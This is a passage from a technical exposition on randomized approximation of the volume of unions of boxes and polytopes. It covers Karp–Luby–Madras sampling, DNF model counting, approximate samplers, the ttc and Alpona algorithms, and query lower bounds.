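3. Test randomly chosen pieces until one contains x, then return to step 2 for a new point.
4. As soon as the total number of tests reaches T, even in the middle of step 3, stop. If M points are complete, return T·S_1/(nM).

The formula in step 4 comes from the average number of tests per point, T/M, which estimates nρ. Multiplying T/M by S_1/n gives an estimate of U.

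For the three rectangles and ε = 0.1, T is about 5,490. A point takes 17/8 tests on average, so the algorithm completes about 2,583 points. If it completes 2,600, it returns 5,490 × 24/(3 × 2,600), or about 16.9.

For 1,000 pieces and the same ε, T is about 1.83 million. If the pieces are disjoint, the algorithm draws about 1,830 points and runs 1,000 tests on each. If the pieces all coincide, it draws 1.83 million points and tests each one once. Disjoint pieces need fewer points because ρ is large, and the algorithm adjusts to this without needing the value of ρ in advance.

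A fixed sample size has to allow for the worst case. According to Karp, averaging 1/k(x) over 4.5n ln(2/δ)/ε² points gives a relative approximation with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 pieces, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/4, this requires 936,000 points and more than 900 million tests, about 500 times as many as the self-adjusting algorithm uses. For the three rectangles, it requires 2,807 points and 5,614 tests, about as many as the self-adjusting algorithm uses.

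The dimension affects only how long each query takes, so the total time for boxes is of order nd/ε². The guarantee still holds when the queries have small errors, which matters for polytopes because their volumes are hard to compute exactly. Bringmann and colleagues proved that no algorithm that learns about the pieces only through such queries can reduce the number of queries by more than a constant factor.

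### Why the stopping rule works

The variances alone don't prove that the algorithm succeeds with probability 3/4, because the waiting times have no upper limit and the number of points depends on how long the earlier points took. To deal with both difficulties, the proof uses the number of tests that a fixed number of points would need.

The returned value lies within a factor 1 ± ε of U exactly when

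T/((1 + ε)nρ) ≤ M ≤ T/((1 − ε)nρ).

For the rectangles, M must be between 2,349 and 2,870. Let ℓ = T/((1 + ε)nρ), ignoring rounding to a whole number. If M is too small, then the first ℓ points together took more than T tests, which is more than 1 + ε times the expected number, nρℓ. So we only need to show that the total for ℓ points is rarely that far from its mean.

Let t again be the number of tests for one point. At a point x with multiplicity k, the formula for repeated trials with success probability k/n gives, for every λ between 0 and 1/2,

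E[e^(λt/n) | x] ≤ 1/(1 − λ/k) ≤ 1 + (λ + 2λ²)/k.

Here E[… | x] means the average at a given x. When we also average over x, 1/k becomes ρ. Since 1 + y is at most e^y, the result is

E[e^(λt/n)] ≤ e^((λ + 2λ²)ρ).

The points are independent, so for ℓ points we multiply ℓ such factors. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a. Applying this to the exponential of the total, with λ = ε/4, gives

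Pr[total > (1 + ε)nρℓ] ≤ e^(−ε²ρℓ/8).

For ℓ = T/((1 + ε)nρ), the ratio ρ cancels and the exponent is −ε²T/(8(1 + ε)n). The choice of T makes this equal to −ln 8, so M is too small with probability at most 1/8. A similar calculation with −λ in place of λ shows that M is too large with probability at most 1/8, so the total failure probability is at most 1/4.

When the pieces overlap heavily, we need more points, but each point takes proportionally fewer tests. These effects cancel, so T depends on n and ε but not on ρ.

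### Counting the solutions of a DNF formula

Karp and Luby's first application was to count the satisfying assignments of a DNF formula. Each piece is the set of assignments that satisfy one AND, and the number of elements replaces the volume. All three queries are easy. If the formula has d variables, an AND that fixes w of them holds for 2^(d−w) assignments. We draw one of these at random by setting the w variables as the AND requires and tossing a coin for each of the others. We test whether an assignment is in the piece by checking the w variables.

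The earlier formula (x_1 AND x_2) OR (x_2 AND x_3) is small enough that we can list every pair of an assignment and an AND that the assignment satisfies.

| Assignment (x_1, x_2, x_3) | Chosen AND | First-piece indicator | 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | first | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | first | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | second | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | second | 0 | 1/2 |

Each pair has probability 1/4, and both estimators have mean 3/4. Multiplying by S_1 = 2 + 2 gives the correct count of 3.

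If each variable is true with a given probability, the same method estimates the probability that the formula holds. We cut the unit interval on axis i into a part for "true", whose length is the probability that variable i is true, and a part for "false". Each AND becomes a box in the unit cube, and the volume of the union of these boxes is the probability that the formula holds. Applications to probabilistic databases and network reliability use this version.

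Suppose that two stations lose contact if link 1 fails or if links 2 and 3 both fail, and that each link fails independently with probability 0.001. They then lose contact with probability 0.001 + 10^−6 − 10^−9. Simulating the links directly takes about 10^7 trials for a standard error of 1%. S_1 is 0.001001, which exceeds this probability by one part in a million, so a single sample of the first-piece indicator has a standard error of 0.1%.

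Karp stresses that the method depends on having the formula in disjunctive normal form. For a CNF formula, a relative approximation would distinguish zero satisfying assignments from one or more, and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable. An FPRAS for CNF counting would therefore solve every problem in NP in randomized polynomial time, with a small chance of error. Counting the satisfying assignments of the negated formula, which is in DNF, doesn't help, because subtracting the result from 2^d magnifies the relative error.

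### DNF counters in practice

When DNF-counting programs have similar asymptotic bounds, their details matter a lot. One family of alternatives to the sampling methods uses hashing, which divides the assignments into cells at random, counts the solutions in one cell and multiplies by the number of cells. In *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting*, Meel, Shrotri and Vardi (2017) found that the existing hashing method for DNF had a much worse time bound than the sampling methods, and they improved the method so that its bound matches theirs up to logarithmic factors.

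*Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* (Soos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Pepin, which goes through the ANDs once and keeps a random selection of satisfying assignments. For each new AND, it deletes the stored assignments that satisfy it and adds new ones drawn from it. Pepin thus counts an assignment only for the last AND it satisfies, which is the first-piece indicator with the order reversed. When the store becomes too full, Pepin discards each assignment with probability 1/2 and halves its sampling rate. At the end, it divides the number of stored assignments by that rate.

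In a test on 900 formulas with a time limit of 500 seconds, Pepin finished all of them, an implementation of the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm finished 690, and a hashing program finished 270. The accuracy settings were loose, with ε = 0.8 and a permitted failure probability of 0.36, but Pepin's average error was only about 10% where an exact count was available.

The order reverses at stricter settings. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, set both ε and the failure probability to 0.05 and generated formulas with equal numbers of variables and ANDs. The running times below are in seconds, and a dash means the program did not finish within a day.

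| Variables and ANDs | Pepin | Karp–Luby–Madras | Karp–Luby–Madras with lazy sampling | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 288 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10^4 | 5,579 | 245 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 10^5 | – | 19,836 | 112 | 12.1 |
| 10^6 | – | – | 2,175 | 139 |
| 10^7 | – | – | 27,104 | 1,583 |
| 10^8 | – | – | – | 22,902 |

Both comparisons come from teams testing their own programs on artificial formulas, so the exact factors may not carry over to other inputs. A plausible reason for the reversal, though, is that Pepin stores all its samples together, so its memory use grows as ε shrinks, while the other three programs handle one sample at a time. Burkhardt and colleagues also found that Pepin missed its guaranteed accuracy on some small formulas, and they suspect an error in its published bounds.

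Lazy sampling means drawing a variable's value only when a test needs it. It helps most when ρ is small, because the algorithm then draws many assignments and performs only a few tests on each, so setting every variable in advance would take longer than the tests. Lazy sampling also works for boxes, since the coordinates of a uniform point in a box are independent. We can't draw the coordinates separately in a general polytope because they depend on each other.

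The new algorithm replaces the waiting time with a yes-or-no trial. For each sampled assignment, it draws a random whole number R that is at least k with probability 1/k, for every k. It then goes through the ANDs in a fixed order and abandons the trial as soon as more than R of them hold. A trial succeeds with probability 1/k if its assignment satisfies k ANDs, so the overall probability of success is ρ. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of successes and multiplies the share of successful trials by S_1.

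Yes-or-no trials allow a tighter error bound than waiting times, so the stopping rule needs only about a quarter as many samples. For the three rectangles, with ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/4, it requires 418 successes, or about 590 points on average, compared with 2,583 for the self-adjusting algorithm. The rule would work equally well with the first-piece indicator, which also succeeds with probability ρ.

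Burkhardt and colleagues attribute much of the remaining speedup to the fixed order. The program reads the ANDs from memory in sequence, whereas the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm reads a random one for each test. A fixed order also lets the program start with short ANDs, which are quick to check and more likely to hold. It mixes in some random choices to avoid getting stuck on a long run of short ANDs that all fail.

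They also criticize the standard test formulas, whose ANDs are generated independently. As such formulas grow with the length of the ANDs held fixed, the share μ of assignments that satisfy them gets close to 1, so drawing assignments at random from all 2^d would be enough. For their own tests, they therefore generated groups of ANDs that have several variables in common.

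## From boxes to polytopes: sampling with approximate tools

The self-adjusting algorithm of the previous section uses volume, sample and membership queries. For a box, all three are exact and take O(d) steps. For a polytope, only the membership test is exact, since it checks the point against each inequality. Computing the exact volume of even a single polytope is #P-hard, but random walks inside the polytope give approximate volumes and almost uniform samples in polynomial time. One such walk, hit-and-run, repeatedly draws a random line through the current point and moves to a uniform random point on the part of that line inside the polytope.

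Some slanted shapes still allow exact queries. An affine map multiplies all volumes by the same factor and keeps uniform points uniform, so a parallelepiped is almost as easy to handle as the box it comes from. Unlike in Chan's algorithm, the parallelepipeds don't need to share a set of directions. Balls and cylinders also have exact volume formulas and samplers. For general polytopes, the algorithm has to tolerate errors.

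### How accurate the queries must be

Bringmann and Friedrich first published such an algorithm in 2008. For a piece B of volume V, they allow three kinds of error:

- The volume query returns a value between (1 − ε_V)V and (1 + ε_V)V.
- The membership query gives correct answers for a fixed set B′ instead of B. The two sets differ in a region of volume at most ε_P·V.
- The sample query returns a random point of B′. At every point, its probability density is within a factor 1 ± ε_S of the uniform density.

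The paper states the last condition as an absolute difference between the two densities, which would depend on the unit of length, but its proof uses the relative version above.

Their theorem says that the algorithm returns a value within a factor 1 ± ε of U with probability at least 3/4 if

ε_V, ε_S ≤ ε²/(47n) and ε_P ≤ ε²/(47n²).

The algorithm makes n volume queries and O(n/ε²) sample and membership queries, as in the exact case. For 100 pieces and ε = 0.1, the error limits are about 2 × 10^−6 for volumes and samples and 2 × 10^−8 for membership. Listed polytopes always meet the membership limit because their tests are exact, but the limit matters for convex bodies known only through an imprecise test.

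The errors also raise the number T of membership tests after which the algorithm stops. The paper bounds T by 2,365n/ε², which is about 24 million in this example. Evaluating its formula for T directly gives about 577,000, compared with 183,000 for exact queries.

The accuracy of each query costs far more than the additional tests. Up to logarithmic factors, the random walks that Bringmann and Friedrich cite need d⁴/ε_V² steps for a volume and d³/ε_S² steps for a sample. With the limits above, the whole algorithm needs about

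(n³d³/ε⁴)(d + 1/ε²)

steps. For 100 polytopes in ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^15, without constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of polytopes multiplies the bound by eight, whereas for boxes it only doubles.

### Where the factor n enters the proof

The proof follows the one for exact queries, which bounds the chance that ℓ sampled points need far more membership tests than expected. There the bound was e^(−ε²ρℓ/8), where ρ = U/S_1 is the volume of the union divided by the sum of the volumes. With approximate queries, every sampled point contributes an additional factor

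C = (1 + ε_S)(1 + ε_V)(1 + nε_P)/((1 − ε_V)(1 − ε_P)),

so the bound becomes C^ℓ · e^(−ε²ρℓ/8). It shrinks as ℓ grows only if ln C is smaller than ε²ρ/8. If all the pieces coincide, ρ is as small as 1/n, so ln C has to stay below ε²/(8n).

For 100 pieces and ε = 0.1, ε²/(8n) is 1.25 × 10^−5. The permitted errors add up to ln C = 0.85 × 10^−5, about two thirds of that. Only the remaining third makes the bound shrink, so the algorithm needs about three times as many tests as with exact queries.

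The second factor of n in the limit for ε_P comes from adding up the membership errors. The regions where the tests are wrong have a total volume of at most ε_P·S_1, which can be as large as nε_P·U, so ε_P appears in C multiplied by n.

These limits are sufficient, but they are much stricter than necessary. Suppose that the membership tests are exact and that we average 1/k(x) over the sampled points instead of using waiting times. Let V_i′ be the approximate volumes and f_i the sampling densities. Multiplying the average by the sum of the V_i′ gives an estimate with mean

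Σ V_i′ ∫ f_i(x)/k(x) dx.

Each V_i′ is at most (1 + ε_V)V_i and each f_i is at most (1 + ε_S)/V_i, so the mean is at most (1 + ε_V)(1 + ε_S)U. The matching lower bound follows in the same way. Errors of order ε in the volumes and densities are therefore small enough, regardless of the number of pieces. But the density bound must hold at every point, which is hard to guarantee for a random walk.

### Intersections and the match with DNF and CNF

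For intersections, the same three queries are not enough for a relative approximation. Bringmann and Friedrich show this with co-boxes. A co-box is the unit cube [0,1]^d minus a box with one corner at the origin.

The union of co-boxes is easy to measure because it is the unit cube minus the intersection of the removed boxes, and that intersection is itself a box. The intersection of co-boxes is the unit cube minus the union of the removed boxes. If these are the boxes from the #P-hardness proof at half their size, the volume of the intersection of the co-boxes is the share of assignments that satisfy the monotone CNF formula. For (x_1 OR x_2) AND x_3, this volume is 3/8.

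Counting these assignments is hard even approximately, although every monotone formula has at least one. Bringmann and Friedrich use Roth's result that for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can approximate the count to within a factor of 2^(d^(1−c)) unless NP = BPP. The class BPP consists of the yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

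We can see the difficulty by writing a clause (x_u OR x_v) for every edge uv of a graph. An assignment satisfies all the clauses exactly when no edge joins two vertices whose variables are false, so the false variables form an independent set. If we replace every variable with r copies, and every clause with r² clauses, one for each pair of copies, then an independent set of s vertices in the original graph accounts for (2^r − 1)^s satisfying assignments. For large r, the largest independent sets dominate the count, so even a crude approximation of the count is enough to determine their size, which is NP-hard to compute.

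Unions of boxes therefore differ from intersections of co-boxes in the same way that DNF formulas differ from CNF formulas. Sampling from the individual parts doesn't help with an intersection, because the intersection may fill only a tiny share of each part.

An additive approximation is still possible. We draw on the order of 1/ε² points from the smallest body and count how many lie in all the others. With probability 3/4, the error is at most ε times the volume of the smallest body. Co-boxes are generally not convex, and Bringmann and Friedrich leave open whether intersections of convex bodies can be equally hard to approximate. Intersections of listed polytopes are not, because each is itself a polytope whose inequalities we know.

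### A program for formulas with linear inequalities

*Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) applies sampling to formulas of linear real arithmetic, which combine linear inequalities using AND, OR and NOT. Programs called SMT solvers decide whether such a formula has a solution. The paper's program, ttc, estimates the volume of the set of all solutions.

Their small example is "20 < x < 40 and 20 < y < 40, or 10 < x < 30 and 10 < y < 30". The solutions form two squares of area 400 that share an area of 100, so the answer is 700. In general, ttc works in three stages:

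1. Replace each inequality with a Boolean variable and turn the resulting formula into DNF. Each AND of the DNF then describes a polytope, and the polytopes may overlap.
2. Remove redundant inequalities from each polytope and estimate its volume with a random-walk program.
3. Estimate the volume of the union as the DNF counter Pepin does, with a store of random points instead of assignments.

The first stage can take exponential time and produce exponentially many polytopes. Shaw and colleagues keep the formula as a circuit of AND and NOT gates until this stage. The usual conversion to CNF would add many auxiliary variables, which make the solutions harder to list as a DNF.

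Allowing overlaps can save a lot of work. In one case, 7 overlapping polytopes describe a set that an earlier program cuts into 20,595 disjoint ones.

Pepin counts elements of finite sets, so the analysis of ttc replaces each polytope with the points of a fine grid inside it. The number of grid points, multiplied by the volume of a grid cell, is close to the polytope's volume if the polytope contains a large enough ball. The program finds the largest ball in each polytope by linear programming and uses its size to choose the number of decimal places in the grid coordinates. For 20 cubes of side 2 in 20 dimensions, with ε = 0.8, five decimal places are enough.

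The tests used 1,131 artificial formulas with 6 to 42 polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions. The polytopes were rotated cubes, simplices and zonotopes (sums of line segments). Each program had one processor core and an hour per formula. With ε = 0.8 and a permitted failure probability of 0.2, ttc solved 1,112 formulas. The earlier program SharpSMT, which cuts the solution set into disjoint polytopes, solved 145 in its random-walk mode and 142 in its exact-volume mode. With ε lowered to 0.1, ttc solved only two fewer formulas.

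For the 142 formulas with exact volumes, ttc had a median error of 5.9% and a maximum of 39%, well below the permitted 80%. These are the easier formulas, since the exact program could finish them.

The choice of formulas favours ttc. Each formula is an OR of intersecting polytopes, so converting it to DNF, the exponential stage, never took more than 1.2 seconds. Heavy overlap is also the worst case for programs that need disjoint pieces. Shaw and colleagues left out SMT-LIB, the standard collection of formulas in this field, because it contains regions as thin as 10^−7 that the other programs wrongly treated as having no volume. They also postponed a comparison with the closest earlier method, by Abboud, Ceylan and Dimitrov, after its prototype returned inconsistent volumes. That method extends the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm and needs queries with errors of order ε²/n, whereas the analysis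 of ttc allows errors of order ε.

Neural networks pose a further obstacle for ttc. If a formula has a separate variable for the output of each ReLU unit, equations tie these variables to the inputs, so the solution set is flat and has zero volume. Shaw and colleagues leave such formulas to future work. To measure the violating set, we would first have to write each polytope's inequalities in terms of the inputs alone.

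### Proven and actual walk lengths

The guarantee for ttc assumes accurate volumes and samples, but the program stops its random walks far short of the lengths proven to provide them. For hit-and-run, Shaw and colleagues cite a proven length of about 10^10·d² steps per sample but describe using d steps. In 20 dimensions, this is 20 steps instead of 4 × 10^12. The proven length for volumes is about 10^16·d³ steps, but ttc stops when its estimate appears to have converged. SharpSMT's random-walk mode takes similar shortcuts.

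Even the full walk length wouldn't complete the proof. The hit-and-run theorem guarantees that the distribution of the final point is close to uniform in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. If this distance is 0.001, the sampler may never land in a region with 0.1% of the volume. But the analysis of ttc, like that of Bringmann and Friedrich, requires the sampler's density to be close to the uniform density at every point.

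### A sunflower that hides half its volume

A small error in total variation can lead to a large error in the volume of a union. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues prove this with sunflower families in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (preprint, November 2026). In a sunflower, all the pieces share a common core, and each piece has a small petal that no other piece touches.

With three pieces in the plane, the core can be an equilateral triangle. We attach a low triangle to each side as a petal, and each piece is the core plus one petal. The same construction works for n pieces in n − 1 dimensions, where the core is a regular simplex with n facets. All the pieces are convex polytopes.

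The earlier example of 1,000 pieces, with a core of volume 1 and 0.001 more in each piece, has the volumes of such a sunflower, with U = 2 and S_1 = 1,001. Under exact sampling, the average of 1/k(x) has two parts:

| Part of the union | Probability of a sample | 1/k | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,000/1,001 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,001 |
| Petals | 1/1,001 | 1 | 1/1,001 |

Multiplying the total, 2/1,001, by S_1 gives the correct volume of 2. Half of this estimate comes from the one sample in 1,001 that lands in a petal.

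Now suppose that each sampler returns uniform points from the core and none from the petal. Its error in total variation is 1/1,001, less than 0.1%. Every sampled point then lies in all 1,000 pieces, so the average of 1/k(x) is 1/1,000 and the estimate is about 1.

No analysis of the samples can repair this. Suppose the volume query returns 1 for every piece, which is also wrong by only 0.1%. An algorithm limited to volume and sample queries then receives the same information as it would from 1,000 identical copies of the core with perfect queries. The union has volume 2 for the original pieces and 1 for the copies, and no answer is within 10% of both. The algorithm must therefore fail with probability at least 1/2 on at least one of the two inputs. Testing which pieces contain the sampled points doesn't help either, because every piece contains all of them. With petals of this size, 223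 pieces are enough to rule out an accuracy of 10%.

The proof treats the pieces as black boxes, but when polytopes are given as lists of inequalities, an algorithm can compare the lists and detect immediately that the pieces differ. The proof's sampler is also an extreme case, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, because a real random walk would enter the petals at least sometimes.

They ran ttc on 26 unions of boxes and 20 sunflowers, using walks of 1000d steps. They attribute this length to the ttc implementation, although Shaw and colleagues' paper gives d. The error tended to grow as the boxes became thinner and as the sunflowers gained petals, and it exceeded the 20% target on some inputs. Short walks are therefore less accurate on the thin regions that Shaw and colleagues had left out.

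One remedy is to make each sampler more accurate as the number of pieces grows. If the volumes are exact, a total variation error of τ in every sampler changes the average of 1/k(x) by at most τ, because 1/k(x) lies between 0 and 1. The correct average is at least 1/n, so the relative error in the estimate is at most nτ. A total variation error of order ε/n is therefore small enough.

### A sampler condition with a small exception

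Banerjee and colleagues replace total variation with a condition they call (η, β)-closeness. A point of a piece is bad if the sampling density there is not within a factor 1 ± η of the uniform density. A sampler is (η, β)-close to uniform if the bad points make up at most a fraction β of the piece's volume and the sampler returns a bad point with probability at most 2β. The condition does not otherwise restrict the density at bad points.

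Their algorithm, Alpona, requires η = ε/32 and β = ε/(32n). The bad regions then have total volume at most β·S_1, which is at most εU/32 because S_1 is at most nU. For the sunflower with 1,000 pieces and ε = 0.1, the bad region may fill at most about 3 millionths of a piece. A petal fills about a thousandth of a piece, so the condition excludes a sampler that ignores the petal.

For 100 pieces and ε = 0.1, the permitted errors compare as follows.

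| | Bringmann and Friedrich | Alpona |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error of each volume | 2.1 × 10^−6 | 3.1 × 10^−3 |
| Relative error of the sampling density | 2.1 × 10^−6 | 3.1 × 10^−3 |
| Share of a piece where the density may be wrong | 0 | 3.1 × 10^−5 |

The looser limit on volume errors has the largest effect on the running time. The time needed to estimate a volume grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so this limit alone reduces the time for each estimate by a factor of about two million. But the direct calculation with 1/k(x) already shows that errors of order ε are small enough if the density is nearly right everywhere. The new part is the bad region, which makes the condition provable for hit-and-run. By Markov's inequality, a total variation error of at most ηβ/2 implies (η, β)-closeness, and the number of steps in the known bounds grows only with the logarithm of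 the required accuracy.

### How Alpona works

Alpona updates its store of random points in the same way as Pepin and ttc. Its sampling rate p starts at 1 and halves whenever the store would exceed its limit. At the end, Alpona returns the number of stored points divided by p. It draws a Poisson number of points from each piece, with mean p times the piece's estimated volume. With perfect queries, the final number of points in a region of volume v would be Poisson with mean pv. Poisson counts in disjoint regions are independent and remain Poisson after random discarding, so Alpona can work with volumes directly and doesn't need the grid from the analysis of ttc.

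The proof counts points from good and bad regions separately. In the good regions, the errors in volume and density change the expected count by a factor within 1 ± ε/15. The bad regions add at most about ε/15 of the correct count on average. Standard Poisson tail bounds then show that the actual counts are close enough to these averages.

As printed, the algorithm works only if the union has a large volume. For the three rectangles from the first section, whose union has area 17, it would never halve p. It would store about 17 points and return their number, which is within 10% of 17 only about 28% of the time. We can fix this by measuring lengths in a much smaller unit, so that the same union has a volume in the millions.

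Alpona makes n volume queries and O((n/ε²) log(n/δ)) sample queries, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The store holds at most 576 ln(16n/δ)/ε² points, which is about 505,000 for 100 pieces, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/4. Alpona may refill the store for each piece, so it draws at most about 50 million samples, compared with at most 577,000 for Bringmann and Friedrich's algorithm. Alpona therefore doesn't save queries, but each query can be much less accurate.

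The running time also depends on the shape of the pieces. Let R be the radius of a ball that contains a piece and r the radius of a ball inside it, so R/r is large for long or thin pieces. Up to logarithmic factors, Alpona takes n·d³(R/r)²/ε² steps. The paper's introduction states a smaller bound for elongated pieces, but its detailed calculation gives the bound above. This bound is linear in n, compared with n³ in the 2008 analysis.

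The constants still put a guaranteed run out of reach. From earlier work on hit-and-run, Banerjee and colleagues derive a sufficient walk length of

10^11 · d³(R/r)² · (ln(2R/d_0) + 2 ln(32/ε) + ln n)

steps, where d_0 is the distance from the starting point to the boundary. For a ten-dimensional cube, with the walk starting at the centre, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.8 × 10^16 steps for a single sample. At a billion steps per second, it would take about seven months.

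The paper also proves a new bound on the walk length, in which log n is multiplied by d² instead of d³. This improves the order of the total running time only when the number of pieces is exponential in the dimension. The paper's example has e^(d²) pieces, which is more than 10^43 polytopes in ten dimensions.

Limited overlap makes the sampler condition easier to meet. If no point lies in more than K pieces, S_1 is at most KU, and Alpona can use β = ε/(32K) instead of ε/(32n). In the sunflower, K equals n, so the condition stays the same. For the disjoint polytopes of a network's violating set, approximate volumes are enough, because if each is within a factor 1 ± ε of the true volume, their sum is within the same factor of the true total.

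## How many queries an estimate needs

The self-adjusting algorithm of 1989 makes O(n/ε²) volume, sample and membership queries, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Bringmann and colleagues proved that any algorithm limited to these queries must make Ω(n/ε²) of them to return a relative approximation with probability at least 2/3. The bound applies only to the number of queries, so unlimited computation between them doesn't reduce the number needed. It also holds for algorithms that can test any point, not only sampled ones.

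The earlier lower bound was only of order n + 1/ε². For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 20,000, whereas n/ε² is 10^8.

An algorithm needs more information to use fewer queries than the new bound requires. If the pieces are guaranteed to be disjoint, for example, it can add up their volumes after n queries. For boxes, it can read the corner coordinates.

### Two shapes that encode a comparison

The proof starts with two hidden lists, x and y, each with ℓ entries that are +1 or −1. Their inner product, x_1y_1 + … + x_ℓy_ℓ, is the number of positions where the lists agree minus the number where they differ. Suppose we know that it is either at least √ℓ or at most −√ℓ. By a known result, telling which requires reading a number of entries proportional to ℓ. For random lists, the inner product is typically about √ℓ in size, so a small sample of positions can't reliably separate the two cases.

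We can turn the list x into a shape X with one unit cell per position, in the upper row for +1 and the lower row for −1. The list y gives a shape Y in the same way. The two cells at a position coincide if the lists agree there, and otherwise the union contains both. If the lists differ in k positions, the union has area ℓ + k and the inner product is ℓ − 2k. For example, the lists (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1) differ in two positions, so the union has area 8 and the inner product is 2.

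For ε = 0.01, the proof uses lists of length ℓ = 1/(16ε²) = 625. The union has area at most 925 if the inner product is at least 25, and at least 950 if the inner product is at most −25. An estimate within 1% is at most 934.25 in the first case and at least 940.5 in the second, so it is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Volume queries provide none of this information, because both shapes have area ℓ whatever the entries are. A sample or membership query reveals at most one entry, so the algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to ℓ, which is of order 1/ε².

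### Scattering each entry over n pieces

The proof gains the factor n by splitting X and Y into n pieces each, so that most queries reveal no entry.

Each position becomes a block of n columns. The entry x_j gives n cells, one in each column of block j, all in the upper row or all in the lower row. A random permutation assigns one of these cells to each of the n pieces of X. The proof treats y the same way, with new permutations. All 2n pieces also share a band of nℓ cells that runs along a middle row through every block.

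Every piece has area (n + 1)ℓ. The band contributes nℓ to the union, each agreement contributes n and each difference 2n, so

U = (5/2)nℓ − (n/2) · (inner product of x and y).

The band makes up at most half of the union, and a relative approximation with ε = 1/(6√ℓ) still separates the two cases. But a random point from a piece lies in the band with probability n/(n + 1), and a point there gives no information about the hidden entry. The answer to a membership query outside the band depends on the hidden entry only if the query tests the one column of the block where that piece has its cell. With either kind of query, finding one entry takes on the order of n queries. The algorithm needs on the order of ℓ entries, so the total is of order nℓ, or n/ε².

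The proof must also rule out clever sequences of tests. Suppose some strategy often found the right column within m tests, where m is much smaller than n. We could then describe a random permutation of n items by giving the number of the first successful test and the order of the other n − 1 items. This takes about log(n/m) fewer bits than listing the whole permutation. No method can describe random permutations in fewer than log(n!) bits on average, so early successes must be rare.

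The constant factor in this proof is less than 1/180,000. For 1,000 pieces and ε = 0.01, the bound rules out only algorithms that make fewer than about 28 queries. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of queries grows, but not for estimating how many a particular input needs.

The pieces in the proof are comb-shaped polygons in the plane, with teeth above and below the band. They aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faster query algorithm for convex polytopes.

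### Sorting boxes by shape

For boxes in a fixed dimension, Bringmann and colleagues give an algorithm that takes

O((n + 1/ε²) · log^(2d+1) n)

steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Like Alpona, it draws a Poisson number of random points from the union, with density p, and divides the total count by p to estimate U. A mean count of 4/ε² is enough for a failure probability of at most 1/4, and taking the median of several runs reduces it further. To choose p, the algorithm first estimates U to within a factor of 2 from 40n trials of an indicator like the first-piece indicator.

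The algorithm builds nested segment trees from the coordinates and uses them to check in O(log^(d+1) n) steps whether a point lies in any of the boxes from the i-th onwards. Testing each point against all n boxes would take too long.

Heavy overlap is the other obstacle. Drawing points from every box separately would produce pS_1 points on average, which can be n times as many as the union needs. The algorithm avoids this by drawing points from groups of boxes with similar shapes:

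1. Put two boxes in the same class if, in every direction, their side lengths lie between the same two consecutive powers of 2.
2. For each class, lay a grid whose cells have the smaller of these powers as side lengths. Draw points with density p from all cells that meet a box of the class, and keep those that lie in at least one of its boxes.
3. Discard every point that also lies in a box of a later class.
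4. Count the remaining points and divide by p.

Of the rectangles in the first section, A and B measure 4 × 2 and C measures 2 × 4, so there are two classes. A and B together meet four grid cells with a total area of 32 and cover 14 of it. C meets two cells with a total area of 16 and covers 8 of it. C also covers 5 of the 14 covered by A and B, and the algorithm discards the first class's points there. The remaining points represent an area of 9 + 8 = 17.

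A box is less than twice as long as a grid cell in each direction, so it meets at most three cells along each direction. Counting each cell once, the cells that a class's boxes meet have at most 3^d times the volume of the union of those boxes. A thousand nearly identical boxes therefore need about as many random points as a single box.

### Why different classes barely overlap

Step 3 could still waste many points if most of the union lay in many classes. To rule this out, the proof defines two classes as similar if their side lengths differ by a factor of less than n⁴ in every direction. Each class is similar to at most (8 log n)^d classes, where logarithms are to base 2.

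If two boxes come from dissimilar classes, one is at least n⁴/2 times as long as the other in some direction, so their intersection fills at most 2/n⁴ of the longer box. For example, a long thin strip and a short wide one overlap in only a small part of each.

In a collection of classes where no two are similar, any two classes share a volume of at most n² · 2U/n⁴ = 2U/n², because each class has at most n boxes. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of classes, so the overlaps add up to at most U. By the two-level Bonferroni inequality, the volumes of the classes then add up to at most 2U.

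The proof goes through the classes from largest to smallest and selects each one that is dissimilar to all those already selected. Every skipped class is similar to a selected class that is at least as large. The volumes of all the classes therefore add up to at most 2(8 log n)^d · U, however many boxes overlap at a point. For fixed d, the algorithm draws O(log^d n/ε²) points on average and spends O(log^(d+1) n) steps on each, so the points take O(log^(2d+1) n/ε²) steps on average in total.

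### What the logarithms cost

At ε = 1/√n, the leading term falls from n² for the 1989 algorithm to 2n. For a million boxes and ε = 0.001, it falls from 10^12 to 2 × 10^6. The logarithms more than cancel this gain, as the following table shows for the same input. The table uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constant factors.

| Method | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact volume (Bentley for d = 2, otherwise Chan) | 2 × 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^15 |
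| 1989 algorithm, n/ε² | 10^12 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Box classes, without logarithms | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 |
| Box classes, with logarithms | 6 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^20 |

With fewer than about 80 billion boxes in three dimensions, log^7 n exceeds n, so the new bound is larger than n/ε² for every ε. Chan's exact algorithm has a bound of n^(3/2). At ε = 1/√n, the new bound is smaller than that only for more than about 10^28 boxes.

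The bound also omits a factor of 2^(O(d)). The grid contributes 3^d and the number of similar classes contributes 8^d. Their product is about 14,000 in three dimensions and 6 × 10^13 in ten.

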